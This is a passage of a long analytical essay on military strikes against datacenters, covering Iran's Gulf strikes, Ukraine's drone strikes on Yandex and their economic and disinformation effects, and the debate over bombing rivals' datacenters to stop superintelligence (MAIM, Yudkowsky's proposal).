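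The military effect of Russia's strikes on Kyiv is just as unclear, though RUSI notes that Ukraine kept expanding its digital public services throughout the bombardment.

### The economy, and how fast it recovers

The economic damage is much better documented. In the Gulf it was widespread but, for many customers, brief. *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) reports that Careem's chief executive announced the company had fully restored its services after 48 hours. AWS told its customers to move out of the region. By September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, AWS said that most of them had re-established their operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

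The disruption was worse in Russia. On 11 October, traffic was 99% below normal on Yandex's search network and 90% below on its cloud network. Three days later the shortfall was still about 85%. Yandex did not restore its main services until late October, according to the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti (2026). In the meantime, people could not open their stored photographs or pay in shops with the company's app. Taxi drivers took orders by telephone and received addresses by text message.

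Ukraine hit three of Yandex's five datacenters. According to a source cited in UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* who is familiar with the company's systems, losing one datacenter would not necessarily be critical, losing two would cause serious problems, and losing three could endanger its core services. VK's experience is consistent with the claim about losing one. A drone hit one of its datacenters in the Leningrad region on the night of 18 October, bringing the number of confirmed Russian sites to five, and VK said its services ran normally throughout.

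Yandex also recovered more than the first reports suggested it would. Its engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that usually takes months, and recovered 97.16% of customers' cloud data. The other 2.84% is permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex's file-storage service, which keeps copies at several sites, had restored access to 99.99% of its data by 30 November. These figures come from Yandex, which has reason to reassure its customers, but thousands of business customers know whether their data came back, so a large error would be hard to hide.

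Backups saved the data but did much less to prevent delays. A company with a perfect copy of its database still needs servers to run it on, and after October Russia was short of them. Replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to a report in the newspaper Kommersant, summarised in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones*. Market participants thought it nearly impossible to buy large quantities before the end of the year. They also expected cloud prices to rise, partly because datacenter operators had started buying protection against drones. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reports that some Russian businesses began looking at servers in Kazakhstan.

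An attacker should expect to gain less from each further strike, because the victims adapt. Yandex now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines and is spreading its cloud over more sites. These measures cost money, and forcing an enemy to spend it also benefits the attacker, though slowly.

The comparison between Yandex and VK shows that a single hit on a well-prepared company does little economic harm. Ukraine had a large effect because it hit one company three times in four days, and because Russia cannot easily buy new chips.

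### Allies, investors and revenge

According to a RUSI analysis, Iran also wanted to hurt the Gulf states' reputation. These governments have spent heavily to attract American technology companies so that they can depend less on oil and gas, and they need investors to believe the region is safe. Those companies also drive much of the growth in the American stock market, so Iran could hope to embarrass President Trump too. A Georgia Tech article by a doctoral student in international security suggests that Iran may simply have been punishing the Emirates for their ties with the United States.

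Amazon's shares rose by about 3% after Iran's attack, according to Tech Policy Press' *The legal and policy fallout from data center strikes*. If Iran hoped to frighten shareholders, it failed at first. This is weak evidence, though, because only three of AWS's 39 regions are in the Middle East and share prices move for many reasons.

The pressure is clearer in the cost of doing business. The Council on Foreign Relations points to rising insurance costs for these assets, and argues that neither Amazon nor its competitors in the Gulf can reasonably promise customers that the disruption won't happen again. But Vogt and Kollars find that investors have not left the region entirely, and that Saudi Arabia and Oman are committing to datacenters of several gigawatts. Iran seems to have made building in the Gulf more expensive but not impossible. The Emirates responded by reconsidering the design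 of their planned AI campus, which is not a concession to Iran.

The March strikes did make Iran's threats more believable, including its security chief's warning in October that datacenters and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

Revenge is easier to achieve because it requires only the strike itself. Cybernews' *Yandex bot traffic fell, but the troll farm story does not hold* quotes Volodymyr Zelenskyy as saying "We are responding" after the Sasovo attack. If Ukraine also hoped to stop the attacks it was responding to, there is no sign yet that it succeeded.

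### A rival's AI

For a state that wants to slow a rival's AI development, the machines that train the models are an obvious target. Ukraine initially appeared to have hit such machines in its October strikes. All three of Yandex's supercomputers were in two of the datacenters that Ukrainian drones hit, and early reports suggested that all three might be out of service. One specialist said that restoring them could be extremely difficult because of a worldwide backlog for chips and other components.

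Yandex has since said that the supercomputers in two of the datacenters were not damaged and that it has moved them to other sites, according to 24 Chasa's *"Яндекс" загубила безвъзвратно 3% от облачните си данни след атаките*, a Bulgarian report that cites Reuters. Yandex has an obvious interest in saying so. If this is true, Ukraine hit the buildings that housed Russia's best-known AI machines without damaging the machines, and Russian AI lost some weeks or months of work.

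Even destroying all three supercomputers would have changed little outside Russia. The most powerful of them was the 19th fastest in the world in 2021 and has since fallen to between 101st and 200th. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China, and expects the strikes to have a minimal effect on the global race. It also expected them to set Russia's own efforts back further, but it wrote that on 16 October, when the machines were still widely presumed lost.

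Iran may have lost more at Sharif University, whose president said the strike destroyed servers, but Iran was not close to the frontier of AI either. No state has yet tried to slow a leading AI power by bombing it, so the strikes in 2026 didn't directly test whether that works. Slowing such a power is the gain that matters most to the people who first discussed airstrikes on datacenters.

### Did the strikes on Yandex silence Russian bots?

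Zelenskyy told the Warsaw Security Forum on 12 October that it had become "a little easier to breathe" on social networks after the strikes because fewer bots were spreading hatred, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy*. Many people had the same impression, and a widely shared chart seemed to confirm it by showing automated traffic from a Yandex network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak.

The chart came from Cloudflare, an American company that handles and filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare calls any automated request to a website a bot request, and most of these have nothing to do with propaganda. Search engines, for example, use programs called crawlers to read and index web pages. The bots Zelenskyy meant are fake accounts on social networks, which the chart did not measure.

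Cloudflare's *Yandex outage* (2026), whose figures are reported most fully in another article by 24 Chasa, examined which traffic had disappeared. Yandex's search engine and its cloud use separate networks. Nearly all the traffic lost from the search network came from crawlers, and Cloudflare had already verified 93.6% of that network's bot requests as legitimate. The cloud network was more suspicious because Cloudflare had verified none of its bot requests. Bot traffic from the cloud fell by about 40%, and scanning for weaknesses in websites fell by 93%.

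But some of the bots had only moved to other hosts. Before the strikes, a gambling company that uses Cloudflare had been receiving millions of automated requests from Yandex's cloud. These stopped on 8 October, and at the same time requests with the same technical fingerprint and the same unusual web addresses began to arrive from other Russian hosting companies. Over the week, Russian bot traffic to gambling accounts rose slightly, from 167.7 million requests to 170.1 million.

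Cloudflare also found that total traffic to social networks from Russian addresses fell by 0.6%. On one platform, it could isolate the automated requests used to post, reply and like, and those from Russia fell by 5.7%. Cloudflare saw nothing unusual in either figure, but noted that it can only see traffic that crosses its own network.

According to 24 Chasa, bots made 50.4% of all requests from Russian addresses in the first six days of October and about 42% after the strikes. Yandex's two networks had supplied only about 9% of Russian bot requests, so losing all of those requests would have lowered the share only to about 48%. Either something else also changed or the 50.4% baseline is wrong, which is possible because the same article elsewhere gives a pre-strike share of 35.8%. The figures cover requests to websites in general, so they are weak evidence about fake accounts.

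The best argument for Zelenskyy's claim comes from Andriy Kovalenko. He told the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua that some propaganda bots run on virtual machines in Yandex's cloud and write comments with its language model, YandexGPT. That is plausible, and Cloudflare's figures don't rule out a small effect. But even Kovalenko expected the effect to be temporary because other bots use other clouds and foreign proxies. Olga Belogolova, who used to oversee policy against influence operations at Meta, said that such networks are not usually hosted on Yandex, according to UA.News' *Cloudflare found no evidence that Russian influence operations stopped*. Zelenskyy's claim was probably wrong, or at best a large exaggeration.

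### What would be left without a war?

Soon after the Yandex strikes, the historian Phillips O'Brien argued in a newsletter that states will "almost certainly" attack datacenters in conflicts short of war as they learn how important datacenters are. His reasoning starts from information warfare, which he now considers far more important than tanks. If datacenters sustain information warfare, they are worth attacking wherever it is fought, and Russia fights it against countries with which it is formally at peace. He also took Russia's efforts to play down the damage from the strikes as a sign that Russia was worried.

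O'Brien presents information warfare as only one of the things a strike can affect, so his prediction does not depend entirely on the bots. But information warfare is the part of his case that best explains why a state would strike in peacetime, and Cloudflare's analysis has badly weakened that part. Russia's reassurances are weak evidence about the damage, since a government would play it down whether it was serious or trivial.

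O'Brien's prediction also covers much more than airstrikes, so it could come true without a qualifying strike. Vogt and Kollars expect that Russia may threaten datacenters in northern Europe with "gray-zone" attacks, meaning hostile acts kept small or deniable enough to avoid open war. Arson and sabotage fit that description far better than a cruise missile, and the suspected arson attempt in Vilnius may already be an example.

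Most of the other gains depend on a fight that has already started. A state would destroy an army's computing because it was about to attack that army, so the datacenter would not be the purpose of the operation and the strict reading would exclude the strike. Economic attrition takes repeated strikes, and a country that bombs three of its neighbour's datacenters in a week is then at war, whatever it calls the operation. Retaliation in kind requires an earlier attack.

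A government could hit one datacenter to coerce another state without going to war, showing what it is able and willing to do before making its demands. Datacenters suit this purpose in some ways, because an outage is expensive and very visible, while the strike may kill few people or nobody, as at Sasovo and Sharif. The attacker could present it as restraint. However, redundancy works best against a single strike, so the demonstration might not impress anyone. It would also hurt bystanders. According to Tech Policy Press, many of the companies that the Gulf strikes disrupted had no real presence in the Middle East and did not know that their work was passing through it. A threat like the one Iran made in October avoids these problems and requires almost no resources.

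Slowing a rival's AI is the other gain a state could still seek outside a war, and it might want this more in peacetime than in war, since the point would be to act before the rival became too strong. But the datacenters that matter most are in the United States and China, and Vogt and Kollars note that being inside these countries' borders protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. If Yandex's account of its supercomputers is accurate, wrecking the building may also delay the rival by only a few weeks or months. A government would risk war for so short a delay only if it were convinced that the next few months of AI progress could be decisive.

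## Would a state bomb a rival's datacenter to stop it building superintelligence?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the best-known argument that governments will one day think a rival's AI worth fighting over. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect great powers to threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build it alone, with missiles if necessary, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and expect to survive the retaliation.

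If MAIM works as intended, no state will bomb a rival's datacenter. A strike becomes likely only if states fear a rival's superintelligence as much as *Superintelligence Strategy* says they would, but threats aren't enough to stop the rival from building it.

### From fear to a standoff

A state might bomb a rival's datacenter because it fears what the rival could do with superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, argues that if only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop weapons faster than anyone else could copy or counter them. Those weapons might even undermine nuclear deterrence. In the paper's example, an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

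The lead would come from what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research completely and each generation designs the next. A country a few months ahead when this began could end up far ahead. It could also lose control of what it had built, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies. Other states would therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or failed.

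The paper also argues that rivals would notice in time and could intervene. Frontier AI needs datacenters that are so large and give off so much heat that a state can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a competitor's technology. The hardware costs billions of dollars and comes from a fragile supply chain. Protecting all of it would take time and money that the leading country would rather spend on staying ahead.

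A government that knows this should expect to lose its project before finishing it, so it holds back, and so does its rival. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* objects that it is unclear whether this standoff is meant as a prediction or a recommendation. A forecaster needs only the prediction, although a government that followed the recommendation would start preparing the means to strike.

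The threats escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally attacks on things unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons for escalating one step at a time. The other side gets chances to back down, and the attacker finds out whether milder measures are enough. An airstrike is therefore close to a last resort. It also might not hit a datacenter. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists energy infrastructure among the possible targets, and a strike on a separate power station wouldn't qualify.

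According to Jason Ross Arnold's critique in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want companies to build datacenters in rural areas, so that a state could hit one without killing civilians. A threat to bomb an isolated building is easier to believe than a threat to bomb part of a city, and the victim would have less reason to respond with all-out war. But building in rural areas also makes a strike easier to order, which works against the scheme's aim of preventing one.

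### When would a strike pay?

A preventive strike is worth it to the attacker only if

(fall in the chance of the feared outcome) × (loss from that outcome) > expected cost of retaliation.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival will build superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, and rates that loss at 100. A strike that cut the chance to 6% would reduce the expected loss by 0.04 × 100 = 4. If the strike also had a 20% chance of starting a war with a loss of 50, it would add an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the government would be better off not striking. Even removing the danger completely would reduce the expected loss by only 0.1 × 100 = 10, the same amount the risk of war adds.

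These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. They are useful for seeing which beliefs would have to change.

| Case | Gain | Expected cost | Does the strike pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 | 10 | No |
| The strike cuts the chance only from 10% to 9% | 1 | 10 | No |
| The risk of war is 5% instead of 20% | 4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| The feared loss is 300 instead of 100 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
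| The feared outcome is 50% likely, and the strike cuts it to 30% | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| As in the row above, but the war would cost 100 | 20 | 20 | Breaks even |

The change from 10% to 50% is probably the one to watch, because evidence about AI could cause it quickly. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, sets out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war, without putting numbers on it. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can at least match humans, which many people expect to come shortly before superintelligence. A RAND paper that Clark (2025) discusses in *Import AI 430* found that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change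 and a durable advantage for whoever gets there first. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a problem here for people who advise governments on AI, because explaining how powerful it may become could make an attack more likely.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three doubts that an adversary of the United States might have: whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the Americans are on course to get one, and whether they would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40% chance that Washington would then use it that way. Multiplying these gives the 10% in the starting example. If Washington could persuade Beijing to lower the 40% to 20%, the total would fall to 5%, a bigger reduction than the strike achieves, without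 risking a war.

Patell and Guest acknowledge that reassuring an adversary is hard. A promise that binds the United States today might not bind it once it is overwhelmingly powerful, and a later president may want different things. But reassurance can work without being complete, as long as waiting still looks better to the adversary than war.

Strikes are also less likely because the datacenters a state would gain most from bombing tend to be the most dangerous to bomb. The countries whose AI could plausibly frighten a great power enough to consider a strike are the United States and China, and both have nuclear weapons. A datacenter in a small country without powerful allies would be much safer to bomb, but its owner is unlikely to be close to superintelligence.

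The strike also has to be better than less risky options. A cyberattack that cut the chance from 10% to 8%, with a 2% risk of the same war, would gain 2 for an expected loss of 1. It would be worth doing in a situation where the airstrike is not, and if it succeeded, an airstrike would have less danger left to remove.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a darker conclusion from a formal model. It starts with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds

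V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage if that fails, and I is the cost of acting at all. With I at 1 and D at 50, the prize has to be worth about 7 if the strike is 90% likely to succeed and 460 if it is 10% likely. Nuclear powers make sure that their weapons can survive an attack, which keeps π tiny, so waiting is the safe choice. The model treats a race to AGI as the opposite case. A leader that controls its AGI dominates the follower completely, and a leader that loses control ruins them both. The follower has no second strike, and so waiting is not safe.

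The model explains well why a government might panic, but it assumes that the loser cannot hit back, which becomes true only after AGI has made the loser's nuclear weapons useless. A state that bombs a datacenter to prevent AGI acts before that point, when its rival's arsenal still works. That state faces both the danger of waiting, which the model describes for AGI, and the danger of retaliation, which it describes for nuclear weapons.

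### Could a rival tell in time?

Arnold objects that states will not see enough of each other's progress to know when to act. Under MAIM, states would watch computing power, chips and datacenters, but new algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter just as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it had spent considerably less than American companies were spending on their best models, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Progress may also come in spurts too quick for spies to follow, and at least a dozen American laboratories would need watching. The spying is itself a provocation, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal it too.

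A state could misjudge its rival's progress in either direction. The US might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack needlessly. Or it might miss a new model architecture and fail to act in time. A government that fears the second mistake more is more likely to strike early, and if its rival expects this, the rival has a reason to strike even earlier.

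Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict. They reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to agree to inspections. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but in making it they concede that some strikes might come from false alarms. A strike on a harmless datacenter would still count in Isaac King's market.

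Still, uncertainty probably prevents more strikes than it causes. An abstract reproduced in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty could make the pressure to act preventively especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is. Leaders have to order an airstrike and defend it afterwards, but they can put off a decision without announcing the delay. Ambiguous intelligence makes delay easier to justify, unless leaders are already sure they have only weeks left.

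### What would set it off?

Deterrence needs a red line that triggers the threatened response, and Abecassis thinks MAIM doesn't have a usable one. Three of his seven conditions for deterrence concern this line: a rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing it, the other side must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is. The other four are whether the threatening state can act, whether it will, whether the threatened harm outweighs what the rival would gain, and whether the rival's government weighs consequences at all.

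Hendrycks has proposed drawing the red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors. Abecassis replies that this is the latest point at which anyone could react. The step from AI that writes software on its own to AI that produces a decisive weapon might be short, and a strike ordered after AIs had begun designing their successors might come too late. Rivals could also approach the line through advances so small that no single one justified an attack. States also can't rely on threats of sabotage unless the rival accepts inspections, because without them they don't know when to carry out the threat.

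According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that threats can be vague and still work. For example, American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold.

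The reply about timing may be right, but the comparison with cyberattacks is weaker. Everyone would notice if the power grid went down, even if nobody knew beforehand how much damage would provoke a nuclear response. The automation of research has no equally obvious event. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that its early stages may already be visible in AI coding agents' crucial role in AI engineering. No state has treated these agents as a reason to attack. That roughly fits Abecassis's worry about thin slices, but it would also be true if nobody were yet close enough to the line to provoke an attack.

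### Deterrence without retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM clearly lacks four of them and may lack the others. A government can recognize a nuclear attack, detect the incoming missiles, identify who fired them and still retaliate. AI progress has no equivalent of a missile launch, a rival may conceal it, and the threatened response might fail.

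Critics at RAND go further. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated the MAIM proposal soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his view, the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Because there is no clear threshold for an attack, he and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

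Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison with MAD was only meant to help explain the idea. MAIM relies on the threat of preemption, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so it doesn't require an arsenal that can survive a first strike. It also doesn't require proof of who carried out the sabotage, because repeated breakdowns are discouraging even if nobody knows the cause.

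This answers the objection as they describe it, but it makes the threat harder to believe at the top of the escalation ladder. Under MAD, a country retaliates after suffering the attack it feared, whereas under MAIM it has to start the fighting itself, while it is still safe, because of something its rival might do later. Airstrikes are also hard to deny, since missiles leave wreckage and radar tracks. And Iran could not respond to the attacks on its nuclear sites with nuclear weapons, but China or the United States could respond that way to an attack on a datacenter.

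Wildeford and Delaney also argue that a rival can deter such strikes. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the Trump administration said that the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and a missile attack on an American datacenter would be a far clearer provocation. China's leaders might rather risk America dominating them with superintelligence than risk nuclear war.

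A threatened country might also decide that it has little to lose by carrying on. Rehman and his colleagues noted that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up under threat or refuses and suffers an attack. Abecassis concludes that the threat would have to extend beyond AI to have any effect, which would make it a threat of general war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can do some good even against a determined rival. If a state threatens sabotage specifically over a recursion, its rival may choose safer methods. Protecting the project also uses up the rival's money and engineers. A country that ignores every warning and hardens its datacenters has shown its intentions, so others "could then justifiably consider sober next steps".

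That last step is the most relevant to the forecast because it describes how a strike could happen. By then, a government that had adopted MAIM as policy would have warned its rival, tried sabotage, seen it fail, and publicly promised to go further. Backing down would damage its credibility. Such a policy might make a recursion less likely but an airstrike more likely than if nobody had made threats.

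### How much time would it buy?

Even a successful strike may not achieve much. Wildeford and Delaney point out that computing can move to other sites, companies can rebuild, and a military project could go underground. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he knows of, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese AI projects but never stopped them.

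Suppose, for example, that a country's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it but leaves its chip supply intact. The country falls from 100 units to 10. It was due to add another 100 over the next year, more of them late in the year than early, so it is back at 100 after about eleven months. If the attack destroys half the stock, recovery takes about seven months. These figures are illustrative and ignore the time needed to rebuild power supplies and halls. An attacker could cause a longer delay by also bombing chip factories, or by repeatedly bombing new datacenters, but either would mean a long war.

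Hendrycks and Khoja think dispersal and hardening are harder than their critics suppose, at least in the near term, because the largest datacenters give off a lot of heat and defensive work slows a project down. They also want states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They are probably right about the difficulty over the next few years, but King's question runs until 2035, which leaves time for a lot of underground construction.

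*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends almost the reverse, that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that nobody gains much by striking first. Mazarr similarly proposes hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, and suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's progress.

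If resilience works, it reduces the gain from a strike and so makes one less likely in the long run. But the transition could be more dangerous, because a rival that sees datacenters going underground may conclude that it has to act now or not at all. Under MAIM, it would also treat the digging as evidence of bad intentions.

Delaying a rival can be worthwhile if the attacker uses the months it gains to catch up, negotiate, or steal what it needs. Otherwise, it will face the same danger a year later, from a rival that also resents the attack.

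### What has changed by 2026?

AI has progressed quickly since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote, which makes their fears easier to take seriously. Rendall and colleagues give the fullest recent account of whether AI could lead to preventive war. They see several reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible. And it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

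But they don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's best AIs were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace. In terms of the condition above, such evidence would raise both the chance of the feared outcome and the gain from stopping it.

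For now, leaders in neither country seem to think this way. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but a leader who believes he is winning has no reason to bomb a rival he thinks is behind. According to Mazarr, American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so that neither side would gain total control at any single moment. That forecast may be wrong, and he admits that leaders' perceptions will matter at least as much as the truth.

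The country that is behind has the stronger motive. At present that is China, which would have to attack the American mainland to act on it. The United States would have a comparable motive only if China overtook it or seemed about to.

Wildeford and Delaney put the gap between the two countries at about six months in 2025, and it was still a matter of months in 2026. They take this small gap as a reason to doubt that either country will gain a decisive lead. A defender of MAIM answered in the comments that a short gap in time can become a large gap in capability if progress speeds up. If AI research ran ten times faster, for example, a country six months behind would be missing what used to be five years of progress.

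A short delay is also more valuable when the gap between rivals is small. A country six months behind that sets its rival back eleven months comes out five months ahead. But the victim, now behind, has the same motive to strike, as well as a grievance. An attacker that anticipated this would expect to lose its own datacenters next, which makes bombing a close rival much less attractive than the time gained suggests.

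A country that is only slightly behind would do better to steal a model than to bomb a datacenter. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The commenter who defended MAIM argued that stealing a model is a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap. Theft also gives the thief something useful, which an airstrike does not.

Algorithmic progress also makes a strike less effective. A bomb destroys chips, but researchers who know how to train a better model on fewer chips can keep working on the remaining computers. The more AI's gains come from ideas, the less of a rival's programme is inside any one building, and the less an attacker can learn about it from satellite photographs. A strike would still do damage, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

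Formal work from 2026 gives more reason to expect sabotage than airstrikes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) begins by modelling the United States and China as players in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Real governments play many rounds, which gives them more reason to cooperate. Sabotage also includes many acts less severe than a missile strike. In the exercises Abecassis describes, the players commonly used covert methods and then kept racing at a slower pace.

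The AI race could lead to a datacenter strike less directly, through a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would raise the chance of such a crisis turning into a war. Both sides might well bomb datacenters in that war. Those strikes would count under the new-war reading, but not under the strict one unless the war began as an operation against a datacenter.

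### Has any government threatened this?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have said publicly that it would use force to stop a rival's AI project. The nearest thing to a proposal in Washington is *Superpowers and AGI*, a report the Center for a New American Security published in August 2026. It recommends that officials run an exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He told an online event a week later that American agencies should start determining what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, according to a South China Morning Post article quoted by ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*. The article includes military strikes on Chinese datacenters among these measures.

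Some accounts made this sound more definite than it was. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a suggestion to strike in order to keep China from getting AGI first, and says critics widely called it reckless. An exercise to find out whether and when to intervene is a much smaller step, and might well persuade officials not to. The report also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, which weakens part of the case for striking. A country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, and might fail. The report finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal there that it is in Silicon Valley.

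Even so, the report is evidence that respectable people in Washington are now willing to discuss bombing datacenters. Yudkowsky meant airstrikes to enforce an international ban, whereas Stokes wants officials to consider them as part of ordinary competition with China, without a treaty.

Official policy has been more cautious. According to Defense.info, the American defence authorisation act tells the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to assess adversaries' AI, and the department's AI strategy of January 2026 treats computing power as a resource for fighting wars. These measures give the United States a better view of Chinese AI and a stronger reason to regard datacenters as military assets. Neither makes a rival's progress grounds for an attack. Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.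 If either government found a particular kind of AI development intolerable, it could use that channel to warn the other long before launching an airstrike.

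## Could airstrikes enforce an international ban on advanced AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop racing to build advanced AI, and would use airstrikes only against a country that continued. Under MAIM, by contrast, a government would bomb a datacenter to avoid losing a race it was still in. Yudkowsky made his proposal in the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* on 29 March 2023, in response to an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He didn't sign the letter, because he thought it asked for far too little. He expects superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone.

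Yudkowsky's alternative was an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Governments would shut down the largest clusters of GPUs, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, with no exception for militaries. They would lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". By then, the main powers would already have given up the technology themselves. Two days later, Yudkowsky added that he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

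### The objections

The phrase came up at a White House press briefing, and many readers took the essay as a call for nuclear war. Vice's article *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is typical of that reading. Yudkowsky had written that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. He explained in an addendum that he meant the risk that a nuclear-armed holdout would retaliate for a conventional strike, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

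That corrects the headline, but the risk of war remains. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter wrote that the plan made sense for someone who was 99% sure of doom, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20%. However, extinction is worse than a nuclear war that many people survive, so a strike that eliminated a 20% chance of extinction could justify a considerable risk of war. The objection is much stronger against repeated attacks on Chinese datacenters, which the commenter had in mind, because they would be very dangerous and might not stop China. Yudkowsky's plan tries to avoid such attacks by including China in the agreement.

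Other critics pointed out that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it was ready to bomb non-members, and cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. A defender on the forum added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria and noted that neither attack led to a war. Someone replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. Another reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* observed that governments had limited the spread of nuclear weapons, sometimes by force, without signing a treaty to bomb suspected reactors. This is a good argument against writing airstrikes into a treaty, but it also suggests that a ban could lead to a strike even if the treaty didn't mention airstrikes.

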